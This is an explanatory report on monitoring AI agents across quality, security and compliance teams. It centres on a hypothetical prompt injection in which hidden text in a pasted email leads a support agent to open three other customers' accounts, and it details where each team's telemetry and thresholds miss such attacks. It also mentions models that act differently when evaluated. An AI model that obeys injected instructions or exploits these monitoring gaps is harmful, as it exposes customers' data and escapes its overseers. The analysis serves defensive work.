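# Monitoring AI agents for quality, security and compliance: separate channels and integrated systems

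## What an agent run records, and the three questions asked of it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a database, an email account or a code shell. Organisations that use agents generally check whether the agent does its job well (quality monitoring), whether anyone is attacking or misusing it (security monitoring), and whether it follows the law and internal rules (compliance monitoring). Different teams tend to do this work, with their own tools and records. An attack can therefore appear in one team's data as an unexplained figure, while another team holds the record that would explain it. How well a team can detect an attack from such a figure depends first on what is recorded while the agent works.

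### Agents and runs

The model in an agent only produces text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. The program sends the model the task and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns either an answer or a tool request, which names the tool and its arguments. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A run is one execution of this loop, from receiving the task to the final result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, mentions agents that fetch a customer's purchase history, answer a colleague's email or complete a financial transaction. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that such systems can also use memory and communicate with other agents.

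In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs an agent that answers customer-support tickets. A customer asks when her refund will arrive and pastes in an email from the seller. The email contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, for any assistant reading it to open the account records of three other customers before replying. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, opens the three accounts, and correctly tells the customer that her refund will arrive on Thursday.

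This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker has gained nothing yet, since the reply contains none of the other customers' details. But the agent has opened three accounts without a reason, and a slightly longer instruction could have told it to send the details elsewhere.

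### How steps become a trace

Engineers reconstruct a run from its telemetry, the data a running system sends out about itself. The basic unit is the span, one timed step such as a model call or a tool call. In OpenTelemetry, a span has a name, start and end times, attributes, and the identifier of its parent, the larger step it belongs to. The first span, the root, has no parent. Because every other span points to its parent, software can assemble the spans of a run into a trace, which OpenTelemetry describes as a directed acyclic graph (points joined by one-way links that never form a loop). The steps may run on different machines, but each program must pass the identifiers on to the next, or the trace breaks into pieces.

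A simplified trace of the support run, with invented figures, looks like this:

```
invoke_agent support-agent              8.9 s
├─ chat                                 1.2 s   1,200 tokens in
├─ execute_tool read_ticket             0.2 s
├─ chat                                 1.4 s   1,900 tokens in
│  └─ guardrail: input check, allow     0.3 s
├─ execute_tool get_order               0.3 s
├─ chat                                 1.9 s   2,300 tokens in
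├─ execute_tool get_account             0.3 s
├─ execute_tool get_account             0.3 s
├─ execute_tool get_account             0.3 s
├─ chat                                 2.6 s   4,100 tokens in
└─ execute_tool send_reply              0.4 s
```

Each `chat` line is a model call. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The input grows with each call because the program resends all the accumulated text, and it jumps at the last call because that text now includes three account records. The run took 9 seconds and used 9,500 input tokens. Without the hidden line, the agent would have made three model calls and no account lookups, and the run would have taken about 6 seconds and used about 5,400 input tokens.

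For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for the names of the requested and responding models, the input and output token counts, the reason the model stopped, and the type of any error. A tool call has fields for the tool's name and the call's identifier. The span for the whole agent adds the agent's version and a conversation identifier, which an analyst can use to find other runs in the same customer conversation. The field names may still change, because OpenTelemetry labels the conventions as under development. A notice on its site, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository for the current version.

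Many systems use several agents that hand work to one another, so their records also include the messages between agents. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a tracing tool for such systems in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. The tool records a session span for the whole run, spans for phases such as planning and coding, and a span for each agent's turn. Beneath these are the model calls, tool calls and messages. The tool records each message twice, once when an agent sends it and once when another receives it, with the identity of both agents and of the message.

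In the same study, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Across 30 tasks, each repeated five times, runs grew longer by an average of 48 times the delay and a median of about 14 times. Some of that spread may be ordinary variation, since agents given the same task twice often take different routes. Even so, a run's total duration is a poor guide to where something went wrong. An analyst needs the duration of each span, and often the messages between spans.

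### Guardrail decisions, network requests and the machine underneath

A guardrail is a check that allows or blocks an agent's input, output or action under a stated policy. Its decisions are also telemetry. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* explains that every check that runs in the NeMo Guardrails library gets its own span, with the check's name and a marker if it stopped the request. If the check calls a model, that call appears beneath the check in the trace. Microsoft's tracing library can also attach findings to a decision. Its *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists fields for the risk's category and severity and for the name and version of the policy applied.

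OpenTelemetry's conventions list operations for calling a model, running a tool, retrieving documents and invoking an agent, but none for applying a guardrail, so vendors record guardrails in different ways. Microsoft places a guardrail span beneath the model call or tool call it protects, as in the trace above. In the newer, experimental engine of NVIDIA's library, the main model call and the checks are recorded side by side under one request. An analyst who wants to know which check examined which model call therefore has to write a different query for each arrangement.

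Tools also send requests over the network. If the developer adds the instrumentation, NVIDIA's library can record these as spans with the destination, response status and number of retries. It strips query parameters from the address and leaves out headers and bodies. It records the size of a raw request body, but not of a body in JSON, a common format for structured data. If an agent posted customer records to an outside server as JSON, the span would show where they went but not how much data was sent.

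The operating system can also log the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. These events matter most for an agent with a code shell, because a single tool call may launch a script that does a hundred things, while the trace shows only one span for that call. The operating system's log has all hundred events, but it typically labels them with a process number and a time, not with the trace or ticket they belong to, so somebody has to match them to the trace.

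### Metadata and content

The support agent's trace above contains only metadata: the tool name, length, duration and cost of each step. Content is the text that went into and came out of each step. An analyst can tell from the metadata that the agent opened three accounts, but needs the content to see whose accounts they were and to read the line of white text that prompted the lookups.

OpenTelemetry advises against recording content by default, so prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results are optional fields that a developer must switch on. Its conventions for model calls cite storage cost, regulation, and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. NVIDIA's library also has content capture off by default, but some agent frameworks store inputs and outputs until a developer turns capture off.

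For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference to it on the span. This protects customers because each store can have its own access rules, but an engineer who notices three unexplained lookups may not have permission to open the ticket that caused them. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues instead saves a short preview of a message and a fingerprint computed from its text. An analyst can compare fingerprints to check whether the same message occurred in two runs without reading it, though the fingerprints won't match if even one character differs.

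Organisations with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their traces, so the metadata can be lost too. OpenTelemetry asks developers to supply certain attributes when a span begins, because the decision to keep or drop it may depend on them. For a model call, these are the operation, the provider, the model and the server address. None of them reflects anything unusual the agent does later, so a sampler that relies on them is as likely to drop an attacked run as a harmless one.

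### Three questions about the same run

A channel here is one of the three streams of monitoring, with its own data, alerts and owners. The questions that define the channels are close to those in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That report divides monitoring into six categories, several of them about quality in a broad sense.

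Quality monitoring checks whether the agent completes its tasks correctly, reliably, quickly and at the expected cost. Metadata provides most of the information about speed, cost and errors. Correctness is harder to measure because a person or a second model has to read and judge the reply. Microsoft's *Agent Factory*, a vendor's guide to its own monitoring product, lists automated scores for whether the agent understood the request, kept to the task, chose the right tools and gave a complete answer. An outage needs a response within minutes, but a slow decline in answer quality can wait for days. The engineers or product managers who own the agent act on the results, usually by changing its instructions or going back to an earlier version.

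Security staff want to know whether someone is attacking the agent, misusing it, or doing harm through it. For that they need the text the agent read, the arguments it passed to its tools, the permissions it held, and the underlying network and operating-system events. The support agent finished in 9 seconds, and no analyst reads an alert that fast, so anything meant to interrupt such an attack has to be automatic and receive data during the run. OpenAI's *Tracing module* describes an interface that allows this by notifying monitoring code whenever a trace or a span starts or ends. The default engine of NVIDIA's library builds its spans only after the request has finished, so they can help an investigation but arrive too late to interrupt an attack. After an alert, the security team usually withdraws the agent's credentials, isolates it and finds out what it touched.

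For compliance, the organisation must follow laws, standards and its own policies, and be able to prove afterwards that it did. Useful records include which versions of the agent and the policy applied, what personal data the agent opened and why, what each guardrail decided, and who approved the arrangement. The system has to write these records during the run because nobody can recreate them later. A compliance officer or auditor may not read them for months, but will read them much sooner if a leak of personal data is suspected. Lawyers, compliance officers and auditors act on the findings, and may order a change of policy, notify a regulator or suspend the agent.

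Quality, security and compliance overlap, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories do too. Microsoft's evaluation suite, sold as a way to measure quality and safety, includes a check for indirect attacks (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). Security analysts look at a guardrail decision to see what it stopped, and auditors look at the same decision to see which policy it applied.

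### Testing before release, monitoring, and blocking

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, possibly continuous, of a system that is already at least partly in operation. They argue that testing before release, under controlled conditions, cannot replace monitoring because the same input can produce different outputs and real users behave in ways that testers cannot foresee. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in use. Testing and monitoring can use the same tools, but monitoring applies them while real customers are using the agent. Microsoft recommends scoring an agent each time its code changes, simulating attacks on it before release, and then running evaluations on live traffic with alerts attached.

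A blocking guardrail makes the agent wait until a check has passed, so the check must be quick and must rely on what is known at that point. In the support run, the input check allowed the ticket before the agent had looked anything up, and the suspicious behaviour came afterwards. A monitor can draw on data from the whole run and thousands of earlier ones, but by then the agent has already opened the accounts.

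### What each channel holds of the support run

Suppose the retailer follows the common defaults, with tracing on, content capture off, and a database log of which service account read which record.

| Channel | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A correct answer and a satisfied customer; 9 seconds and 9,500 input tokens where 6 seconds and 5,400 are usual; three extra tool calls | The hidden line; whose accounts the agent opened; whether it had a reason |
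| Security | An input check that allowed the ticket; database reads by a valid account within its permissions; no forbidden connection | The task that the reads were supposed to serve, and so the fact that three of them served none |
| Compliance | An approved agent under a current policy; access to the personal data of four customers | The purpose of each access, unless someone compares the log with the ticket |

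The quality channel passes this run partly because of what it counts as failure. Wang and colleagues discuss a definition under which a step is anomalous if the run failed and correcting that step alone would have let it complete its task. The support run succeeded, so none of its steps can be anomalous by this definition, including the three lookups. Wang and colleagues consider the definition too narrow and widen it to anything before, during or after execution that interrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. The customer got the right answer, so on a plain reading the run contains no anomaly under the wider definition either, even though their classification includes security anomalies.

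A stricter quality check that scores the choice of tools, with access to the content, could well mark the three lookups as unnecessary. The engineers would then receive the finding as a case of poor tool selection and probably rewrite the agent's instructions, and nobody involved would have reason to look for an attacker.

### Cross-channel signals

A cross-channel signal is an anomaly in one channel that is evidence of an attack whose cause or effect is recorded in another. The support run's extra 3 seconds and 4,100 tokens are such a signal. They appear in the quality channel, while the attack's effect, the opening of three strangers' accounts, appears in the database log that security and compliance staff use. Neither record proves much alone, because long tickets also use more tokens and support agents open accounts all day. To link them, an analyst needs a key that both records share,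 ideally the trace identifier. A log that contains only the service account and the time lacks such a key.

It matters whether an attack leaves a weak mark in a channel or none at all, because more data can make a weak mark easier to detect. The support run leaves a weak mark. Its duration and token count are only moderately unusual, so a detector set to catch them will also flag harmless runs, at a rate that depends on how much ordinary runs vary. If fifty tickets carried the same white line, the average cost would rise, and an alert on cost could prompt someone to read the tickets.

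In a variation of this example, the hidden line tells the agent to look up a different order instead of the customer's own. The agent does so but still gives the right date, because the ticket already contains it. The trace shows the usual single `get_order` call, with the usual duration and about the usual number of tokens. If x stands for everything the quality channel records of a run, then x is equally likely with or without the attack, P(x | attack) = P(x | no attack), and no test on x can separate the two kinds of run, however many runs it covers. The order number would reveal the attack, but it is a tool argument, which OpenTelemetry's defaults leave out of the trace. The retailer would have to start recording the argument, or take the number from the database log and match it to the ticket.

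## What practitioners report about divided monitoring

To connect the three account lookups with the ticket that caused them, someone at the retailer would have to read both the trace and the database log and have a reason to compare them. Most evidence on whether real organisations have such a person comes from asking their staff. The broadest official source is NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026), which covers AI systems in general and generative ones in particular, so agents are only part of its subject.

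### How NIST gathered its evidence

In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops. One had 33 attendees from federal staff, another had 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 members of the NIST AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues thank about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. In their methods appendix, they put total attendance at over 250, although the three figures add up to 216.

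At the two small workshops, the organisers asked six open questions, including what people currently monitor and what stops them from monitoring more. At the large workshop, participants proposed their own categories of monitoring before seeing the organisers' draft, then checked the draft for omissions and overlaps. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, chat logs and shared documents. Rao and colleagues describe the quotations as near-verbatim.

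Staff also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87, all released by June 2025. They included papers that described a real case of monitoring or improved the methods for measuring systems in use. To draft the categories, staff sorted the first 23 papers themselves, had three language models propose categories from the abstracts, and combined the results. They revised the draft after hearing from workshop participants. Two reviewers then assigned every workshop statement to a category. They also labelled each statement that described a difficulty as a gap (a neglected area), a barrier (a known obstacle) or an open question. Excerpts from the papers were sorted the same way.

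This method is reasonable for identifying difficulties, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are. About 84 of the 157 people at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, though they could choose more than one role. Some of the complaints therefore probably come from people who study monitoring rather than do it.

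### Six categories and three channels

Rao and colleagues define each category by a question about the system. Most of their categories fit into the three channels used here.

| NIST category | Question about the system | Channel here |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Quality |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure deliver consistent service? | Quality |
| Human factors | Are its outputs good, and is it transparent to people? | Quality, for the outputs |
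| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Security |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Compliance |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | None |

The rest of human factors is about the users, such as who they are and how the system changes their behaviour.

Security and compliance are harder to separate than the table suggests. Rao and colleagues define security monitoring to include misuse, but they classify a complaint about terms-of-service breaches as a compliance matter. The complaint is that many organisations do not watch for these breaches, such as people adapting a model to generate child sexual abuse material. Anyone doing that is both misusing the model and breaking the terms, so either team could reasonably take the case or assume that the other has it.

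Rao and colleagues also counted how often each category came up. Operational and compliance monitoring had small shares in both the workshops and the literature. Security had a larger share in the literature than in the workshops, while human factors had a larger share in the workshops. These counts are only weak evidence that researchers worry about attackers while practitioners worry about users. The workshop counts are of statements, but the literature counts are of papers with at least one relevant excerpt, so a paper that mentions security once counts as much as a paper devoted to it. The small number of compliance statements may also mean that few compliance officers came.

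### Scattered logs and unclear responses

Rao and colleagues list only one barrier under operational monitoring, which is fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure. The parts of a system run on different machines, each with its own log, and messages between them take time, so nobody can capture the state of every agent at the same instant. Logs would be split between machines even if a single team ran everything, but this makes the split between teams worse, because an analyst who wants to match a trace to a database log may first have to assemble both from pieces.

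Workshop participants also said they had no standards to monitor against. One wanted a common layer that would let security monitoring work across providers. Another said each use case had its own logic for computing metrics, which made it hard to build monitoring into a shared platform. A paper in the literature review reports that ISO standards and the EU AI Act also differ on what counts as an AI system, so a compliance team and an engineering team working from different documents could start with different lists of systems to monitor.

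Participants also said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. They asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who had the power to act on a finding. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Rao and colleagues place this remark under sharing incidents across the industry, but the same choice arises inside a company. The person reporting a problem has to decide whether it is a quality fault or a security flaw before anyone has investigated it. For example, an engineer at the retailer who noticed three unnecessary lookups would have to guess which kind of problem they were.

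NIST's *New Report*, the web page announcing the findings, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". Participants mostly described fragmentation between machines, vendors and standards. They said much less about separate quality, security and compliance teams within one organisation, and none of the six questions at the small workshops covered such teams. The report is therefore good evidence that records and responsibilities are scattered, but weaker evidence that they are divided neatly among those three functions.

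### Functionality and compliance lack different things

Rao and colleagues contrast two of their categories, functionality monitoring and compliance monitoring. In functionality monitoring, people seem to have more trouble with how to measure than with what to measure. They lack test cases with known right answers, a baseline for normal performance, and thresholds at which a change should prompt a review. In compliance monitoring, the main difficulty is knowing what to look for, because rules differ between places and keep changing. However, participants also complained that, in monitoring generally, it was often unclear both what to monitor and how.

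*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that handle security alerts. Two practitioners, both subject to EU law, disagreed about the rules on using language models in security work. One was convinced that no regulations applied, while the other considered the regulations "showstoppers". The interviews were about language models as tools for security teams, and monitoring agents may raise different legal questions.

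Each difficulty could leave one channel with nothing to match against the other. Without a baseline, the retailer's engineers cannot tell whether 9,500 tokens is unusual for a support ticket, so the weak signal in the quality data never triggers an alert. A compliance officer who is unsure which obligations apply cannot specify which records the agent must keep. If the engineers became suspicious and asked why the agent had opened those accounts, there might be no record of the reason.

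### What teams that build agents put first

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build agents about their work. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or a final pilot. They also collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents at one of those stages. They recruited many respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks. They caution that their findings are not fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Amazon, Google, IBM, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and other companies supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers worked at IBM or Intesa Sanpaolo.

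The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and said that system design largely took care of security. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three kept agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. One team put its own software layer between the agent and the production tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found that agents could get around these when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

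Such restrictions limit the damage an attack can do, but they do not detect it. Read-only access would not have stopped the support agent from opening three strangers' accounts, because opening an account requires only read access. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though fewer than 30 people answered that question.

Pan and colleagues also asked respondents to sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment". Of the 29 who did so for a deployed agent, 11 put core technical performance (reliability, speed and scale) first, five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance. Security's rank is unknown because it had no category of its own. Defence against attacks was an item under "System Integration and Validation", together with testing and connecting to old software.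 Pan and colleagues present the results as a ranking of challenges, but the question was about importance, and a team may well consider compliance important and find it easy.

Respondents also reported which methods gave them confidence that their agent consistently produced high-quality outputs. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check the outputs and 52% used a model as a judge, often in combination. The survey listed red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, as one of these quality methods, though many companies would call it a security exercise. Checking outputs is a poor defence against an attack like the one on the support agent, because the agent's reply to the customer was correct.

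Slow runs may not attract much attention either. When Pan and colleagues asked for the longest acceptable response time, 66% of 53 respondents allowed minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. A team willing to wait several minutes has little reason to set an alert for 3 extra seconds.

These are mostly engineers' views. The survey's list of roles included quality assurance but not security, compliance or legal staff, and none of its 47 questions covered which team monitors the agent or receives its alerts. A security team at the same company might describe different priorities.

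### Who owns the monitoring

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system primarily responsible for monitoring it, using whatever operational data each can access. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) finds that the main frameworks set out what an organisation must achieve, but not how an engineering team should assign ownership, decide who is on call, or choose when to return to an earlier version. Similarly, threat catalogues describe prompt injection and the misuse of tools, but not who should deal with them.

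*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of industry professionals, gives the most direct account of a division between departments. Participants described siloed departments and unclear ownership of compliance. Technical staff, especially in cyber security and data analytics, talked about vulnerabilities in the system, while staff in marketing and business development thought accountability belonged to outside providers or the compliance department. Participants also seemed to see compliance as an administrative task that distracted people from their department's main goals. The interviews covered AI systems broadly, so they are better evidence for the general pattern of separation than for any specific claim about agents.

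Monitoring is often divided between companies as well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Thirteen were enterprise platforms, on which a business sets up agents for its own work. Neither company sees the whole agent, because the platform's maker cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. HubSpot, which makes business software, holds compliance certifications for its Breeze agents but leaves guardrails specific to each agent to the customer. Only 5 of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

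Staufer and colleagues also found that 12 of the 30 agents offered users no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. For many enterprise agents, they could not tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs. Some of these products may have monitoring that their makers have not publicly described. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

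*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a vendor survey, reported in March 2026 by the consulting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. Only 17% monitored interactions between agents. EY sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits if monitoring looks inadequate. The figures also don't show which teams are responsible for monitoring. A company could truthfully count itself among the 38% if its engineers kept complete traces that its security team never opened.

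Several pressures help to explain why monitoring stays divided. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that monitoring was expensive, that customers might not pay for it, and that competition rewarded speed. Qualified people are hard to hire, and a paper in Rao and colleagues' literature review warns that organisations may lack the expertise to identify attacks on AI. Many of the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* admitted that they did not understand what language models can do. Companies that have promised customers privacy may also be unable to share logs. Monitoring an agent therefore probably falls to the engineers who built it, who understand it best and mainly look for faults.

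People who work in organisations with divided monitoring can describe scattered logs and alerts that nobody owns, because they deal with them every day. Their accounts are a poor guide to how many attacks get through as a result, since they can't report attacks that no team recognised. Counting those requires planted attacks or incidents that investigators have reconstructed afterwards.

### Signals that practitioners expect to notice

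For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts, including specialists in AI security and cyber security operations, about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The experts had most confidence in network traffic to the small number of cloud providers that run the most capable models as a lead. They considered two behavioural signs the most useful to act on, both visible in a system's output. One is over-thoroughness, when a system does far more than its task requires. The other is a mismatch between means and ends, such as highly sophisticated methods applied to a trivial goal. Bollinger and colleagues also list unexpected connections to outside systems and anomalies in billing.

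The experts considered timing patterns, such as days of uninterrupted activity or posts less than a millisecond apart, less useful because they are easy to mimic. The length of a single run, which increased by 3 seconds for the support agent, is a different measurement.

These signals would reach different people. An overly thorough agent makes extra tool calls and uses more tokens, which engineers see in the quality data. An unexpected connection appears in the network logs that security staff read. An unusual bill may go to the finance department, which is outside all three channels.

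The support agent's three lookups are a small example of over-thoroughness. This behavior is hard to use as an alarm because an agent may open extra records to follow an attacker's instructions or to try to be helpful. Bollinger and colleagues grade each signal's value as high, medium or low, and caution that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents.

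## What separate tools and legal rules record

An agent that does far more than its task requires will raise suspicion only if some tool records the extra work and a person sees it. Vendors' documentation and legal texts are good evidence of what the tools in each channel are built to record, but they reveal little about how many attacks the tools catch or how many harmless runs they flag.

### Quality: what Langfuse captures

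Langfuse is open-source software for tracing and evaluating applications built on language models. Its equivalent of a span is an observation, according to Langfuse's *Core Concepts*. Observations form traces, and an optional session groups the traces from a longer interaction, such as a chat thread.

Conceptually, Langfuse keeps a single table with one row per observation. Each row repeats the labels of its trace, such as the user, the session and any custom metadata, so an engineer can search for every `get_account` call in one customer's runs without first working out which trace each call belongs to. Developers can also label the version of the application, which lets an engineer check whether the extra lookups began with a new release. If they did, a bug is more likely than an attacker.

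The user label identifies the person who triggered the trace, who may not be the person whose data the agent opened. In the support run, all three `get_account` calls would carry the identifier of the customer who asked about her refund. An engineer who filtered the table by one of the other three customers would not find the run, even though the agent had opened that customer's account.

Langfuse can also display a trace as a timeline, where each step is a bar with its duration and cost, and can list tokens and cost by user. The three lookups would be short bars of 0.3 seconds each. The last model call would be the longest bar, at 2.6 seconds, so an engineer looking for the slow step would probably open it. If the trace included content, she would find three strangers' account records in the call's input.

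Whether content reaches Langfuse depends on how the developer connects it. Emergence AI, which makes a platform for agents, uses a proxy called LiteLLM that forwards requests to model providers. For each model call, the proxy sends Langfuse the prompt, the reply, the model's name, the token count and the cost. Emergence AI tracks slow responses and errors with separate infrastructure tools, so even the quality channel may keep its data in two places.

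Langfuse lets developers mask sensitive text before it leaves the application. This protects customers, but masking pasted emails would also remove the white text that caused the lookups.

Langfuse collects traces locally and sends them in batches to avoid slowing the application down. A long-running web server has time to send them, but a script that runs an agent once and exits may stop before sending the last batch. Those traces are lost unless the developer's code explicitly sends them before the script exits. An agent with access to a code shell could also cause traces to be lost by shutting down the process that runs it. A missing trace may therefore be the result of a programming oversight or an attack.

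### Quality: scores and alerts

The cheapest way to score a live run is a rule in ordinary code. A rule might check that each reply contains a delivery date, or that the agent opens no more than one account per ticket. The second rule would have flagged the support run, but only if a developer had thought of it beforehand.

Langfuse can also use a language model to score outputs against criteria that the developer writes, including ones that are hard to express in code, such as whether a reply is helpful. But a scoring model that only compares the reply with the customer's question would pass the support run, and one that also reads the pasted email might follow the hidden instruction as the agent did.

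People can review the same records. In Langfuse, experts can attach scores and comments to a single step, a trace or a session. A team can then check the model's scores against these judgements. Reviewing is slow, so a team has to choose which runs to read, and is unlikely to choose one that looks successful.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service has similar monitoring tools. It provides confidence intervals and significance tests for comparing two versions of an agent, which help because an agent's scores vary even when the agent hasn't changed. In production, a dashboard shows performance, quality, safety and resource use together, and engineers can go from a score to the trace behind it. The evaluation suite tests the quality of answers and also checks for vulnerable code and copyrighted material.

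Langfuse triggers an alert when a metric such as cost, latency or an evaluator's score crosses a threshold. The alert can go to a Slack channel, start an automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub, or call a webhook, a web address where another program receives messages. Azure's alerts cover drift (a gradual change in results) and regressions (where results get worse).

Thresholds on averages are insensitive to single attacks. Suppose the support agent handles 200 tickets an hour, averaging 5,400 input tokens each, and an alert fires if the hourly average rises by 10%. One attacked run adds 4,100 tokens, which raises the average by about 20 tokens, or 0.4%. It would take 27 such runs in the same hour to trigger the alert. A threshold on individual runs would be more sensitive, but it would also fire on long but legitimate tickets.

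Engineers work in Slack and GitHub, so they are the likely readers of these alerts. A webhook could forward the alerts to the security team if somebody builds the connection and the team agrees to look at alerts about cost.

### Security: what Microsoft Defender inspects

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, now also covers AI agents in a preview version. According to Microsoft, Defender discovers agents that a company has registered with Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. These can include agents on employees' own computers and agents that other companies built with Microsoft's development kit. Defender could miss an agent that a team builds with different tools and never registers.

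For registered agents, Defender inspects the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses, so it works with content as well as metadata. In the support run, Defender would receive the hidden instruction in the response from `read_ticket`, and then the tool calls for the three lookups that the instruction caused. It might still fail to connect the lookups to the instruction, because the agent has permission to make each one.

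Defender can block a tool call before it runs. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little or no programming, sends an agent's planned action to a connected security system, which approves or blocks it before the agent acts. A company using Copilot Studio can connect Defender, another vendor's product or its own monitor. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that if Defender flags the action as suspicious, it blocks the tool call, notifies the user and creates an alert in the Defender portal.

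The alert depends on a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Without it, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but the security team sees no alert or incident in the portal. The user learns that something went wrong, and the engineers may see a failed run or receive a complaint. The engineers would then investigate a successful block as a quality fault, and might loosen the protection to make the agent work again.

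Setting up the protection also requires two administrators, one who manages Defender and one who manages Power Platform, which companies use to configure Copilot Studio. Both must enter the same application identifier, and a gap could arise if each believes the other has finished.

### Security: from detection to the SIEM

Defender also examines the activity data that Agent 365 collects and raises alerts in what Microsoft calls near real time. Defender checks for prompt-based attacks, unsafe tool use, exposed credentials, stolen data and unusual patterns of execution. Three unexplained lookups might count as an unusual pattern, but Microsoft's description gives no threshold. The description also includes no measure of cost, duration or correctness, so the extra 4,100 tokens in the quality data would probably not contribute to an alert.

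Defender's coverage depends on the platform used to build an agent. Agents built in Copilot Studio get additional real-time protection and alerts, while those built in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, get only the additional alerts. Microsoft began threat protection for Foundry agents on 2 February 2026. The threats it lists include privilege compromise and tool misuse, in which an attacker gets an agent to abuse a service it can legitimately reach. The support run fits the description of tool misuse, so it is at least the kind of attack Defender is meant to find.

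Defender combines an alert with alerts from the company's other Defender products into an incident. Analysts can see which accounts, machines and agents the incident involves and how far the damage may extend. They can also search agent activity alongside other security data with the Kusto query language. Detailed records of what an agent did require the same Microsoft 365 connection that delivers alerts about blocked actions, so a company that has not enabled it gets neither the records nor those alerts.

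Many security teams work mainly in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects and correlates logs from the whole company. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, can import Defender's incidents and alerts through a connector, and other vendors' SIEMs can fetch them through an API. An alert only summarizes suspicious activity, so a company that wants the underlying records in its SIEM generally has to export them too. Otherwise, an analyst who reads in the SIEM that an agent misused a tool may have to open Defender to see the call.

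The same tool call can also reach the compliance channel. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, reports that Defender can inspect Copilot Studio agents' tool calls and that Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, can log the outbound ones. A security analyst and a compliance officer may then have separate records of the same event in different products.

### Compliance: what the EU AI Act requires

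The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of the regulated products listed in Annex I. An agent that answers questions about refunds is probably not high-risk, although data-protection law still applies to the accounts it opens. If the retailer also used an agent to sort job applications, that agent probably would be high-risk.

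Under the Act, a provider develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. These logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and help the deployer monitor its operation.

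Article 12 lists specific fields, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a recruitment agent must decide which events are relevant. It could try to satisfy the article with metadata alone, but an authority might object that tool names and durations are not enough to identify a risk. In its guidance, the appliedAI Institute recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs, users' changes and breaches of performance targets, and defining who may read the logs.

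Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require both providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. This duty applies whichever team's tool holds the log. If the recruitment agent's only log is a trace in Langfuse, engineers who delete traces after 30 days could put the company in breach without realising that their debugging data was also a legal record.

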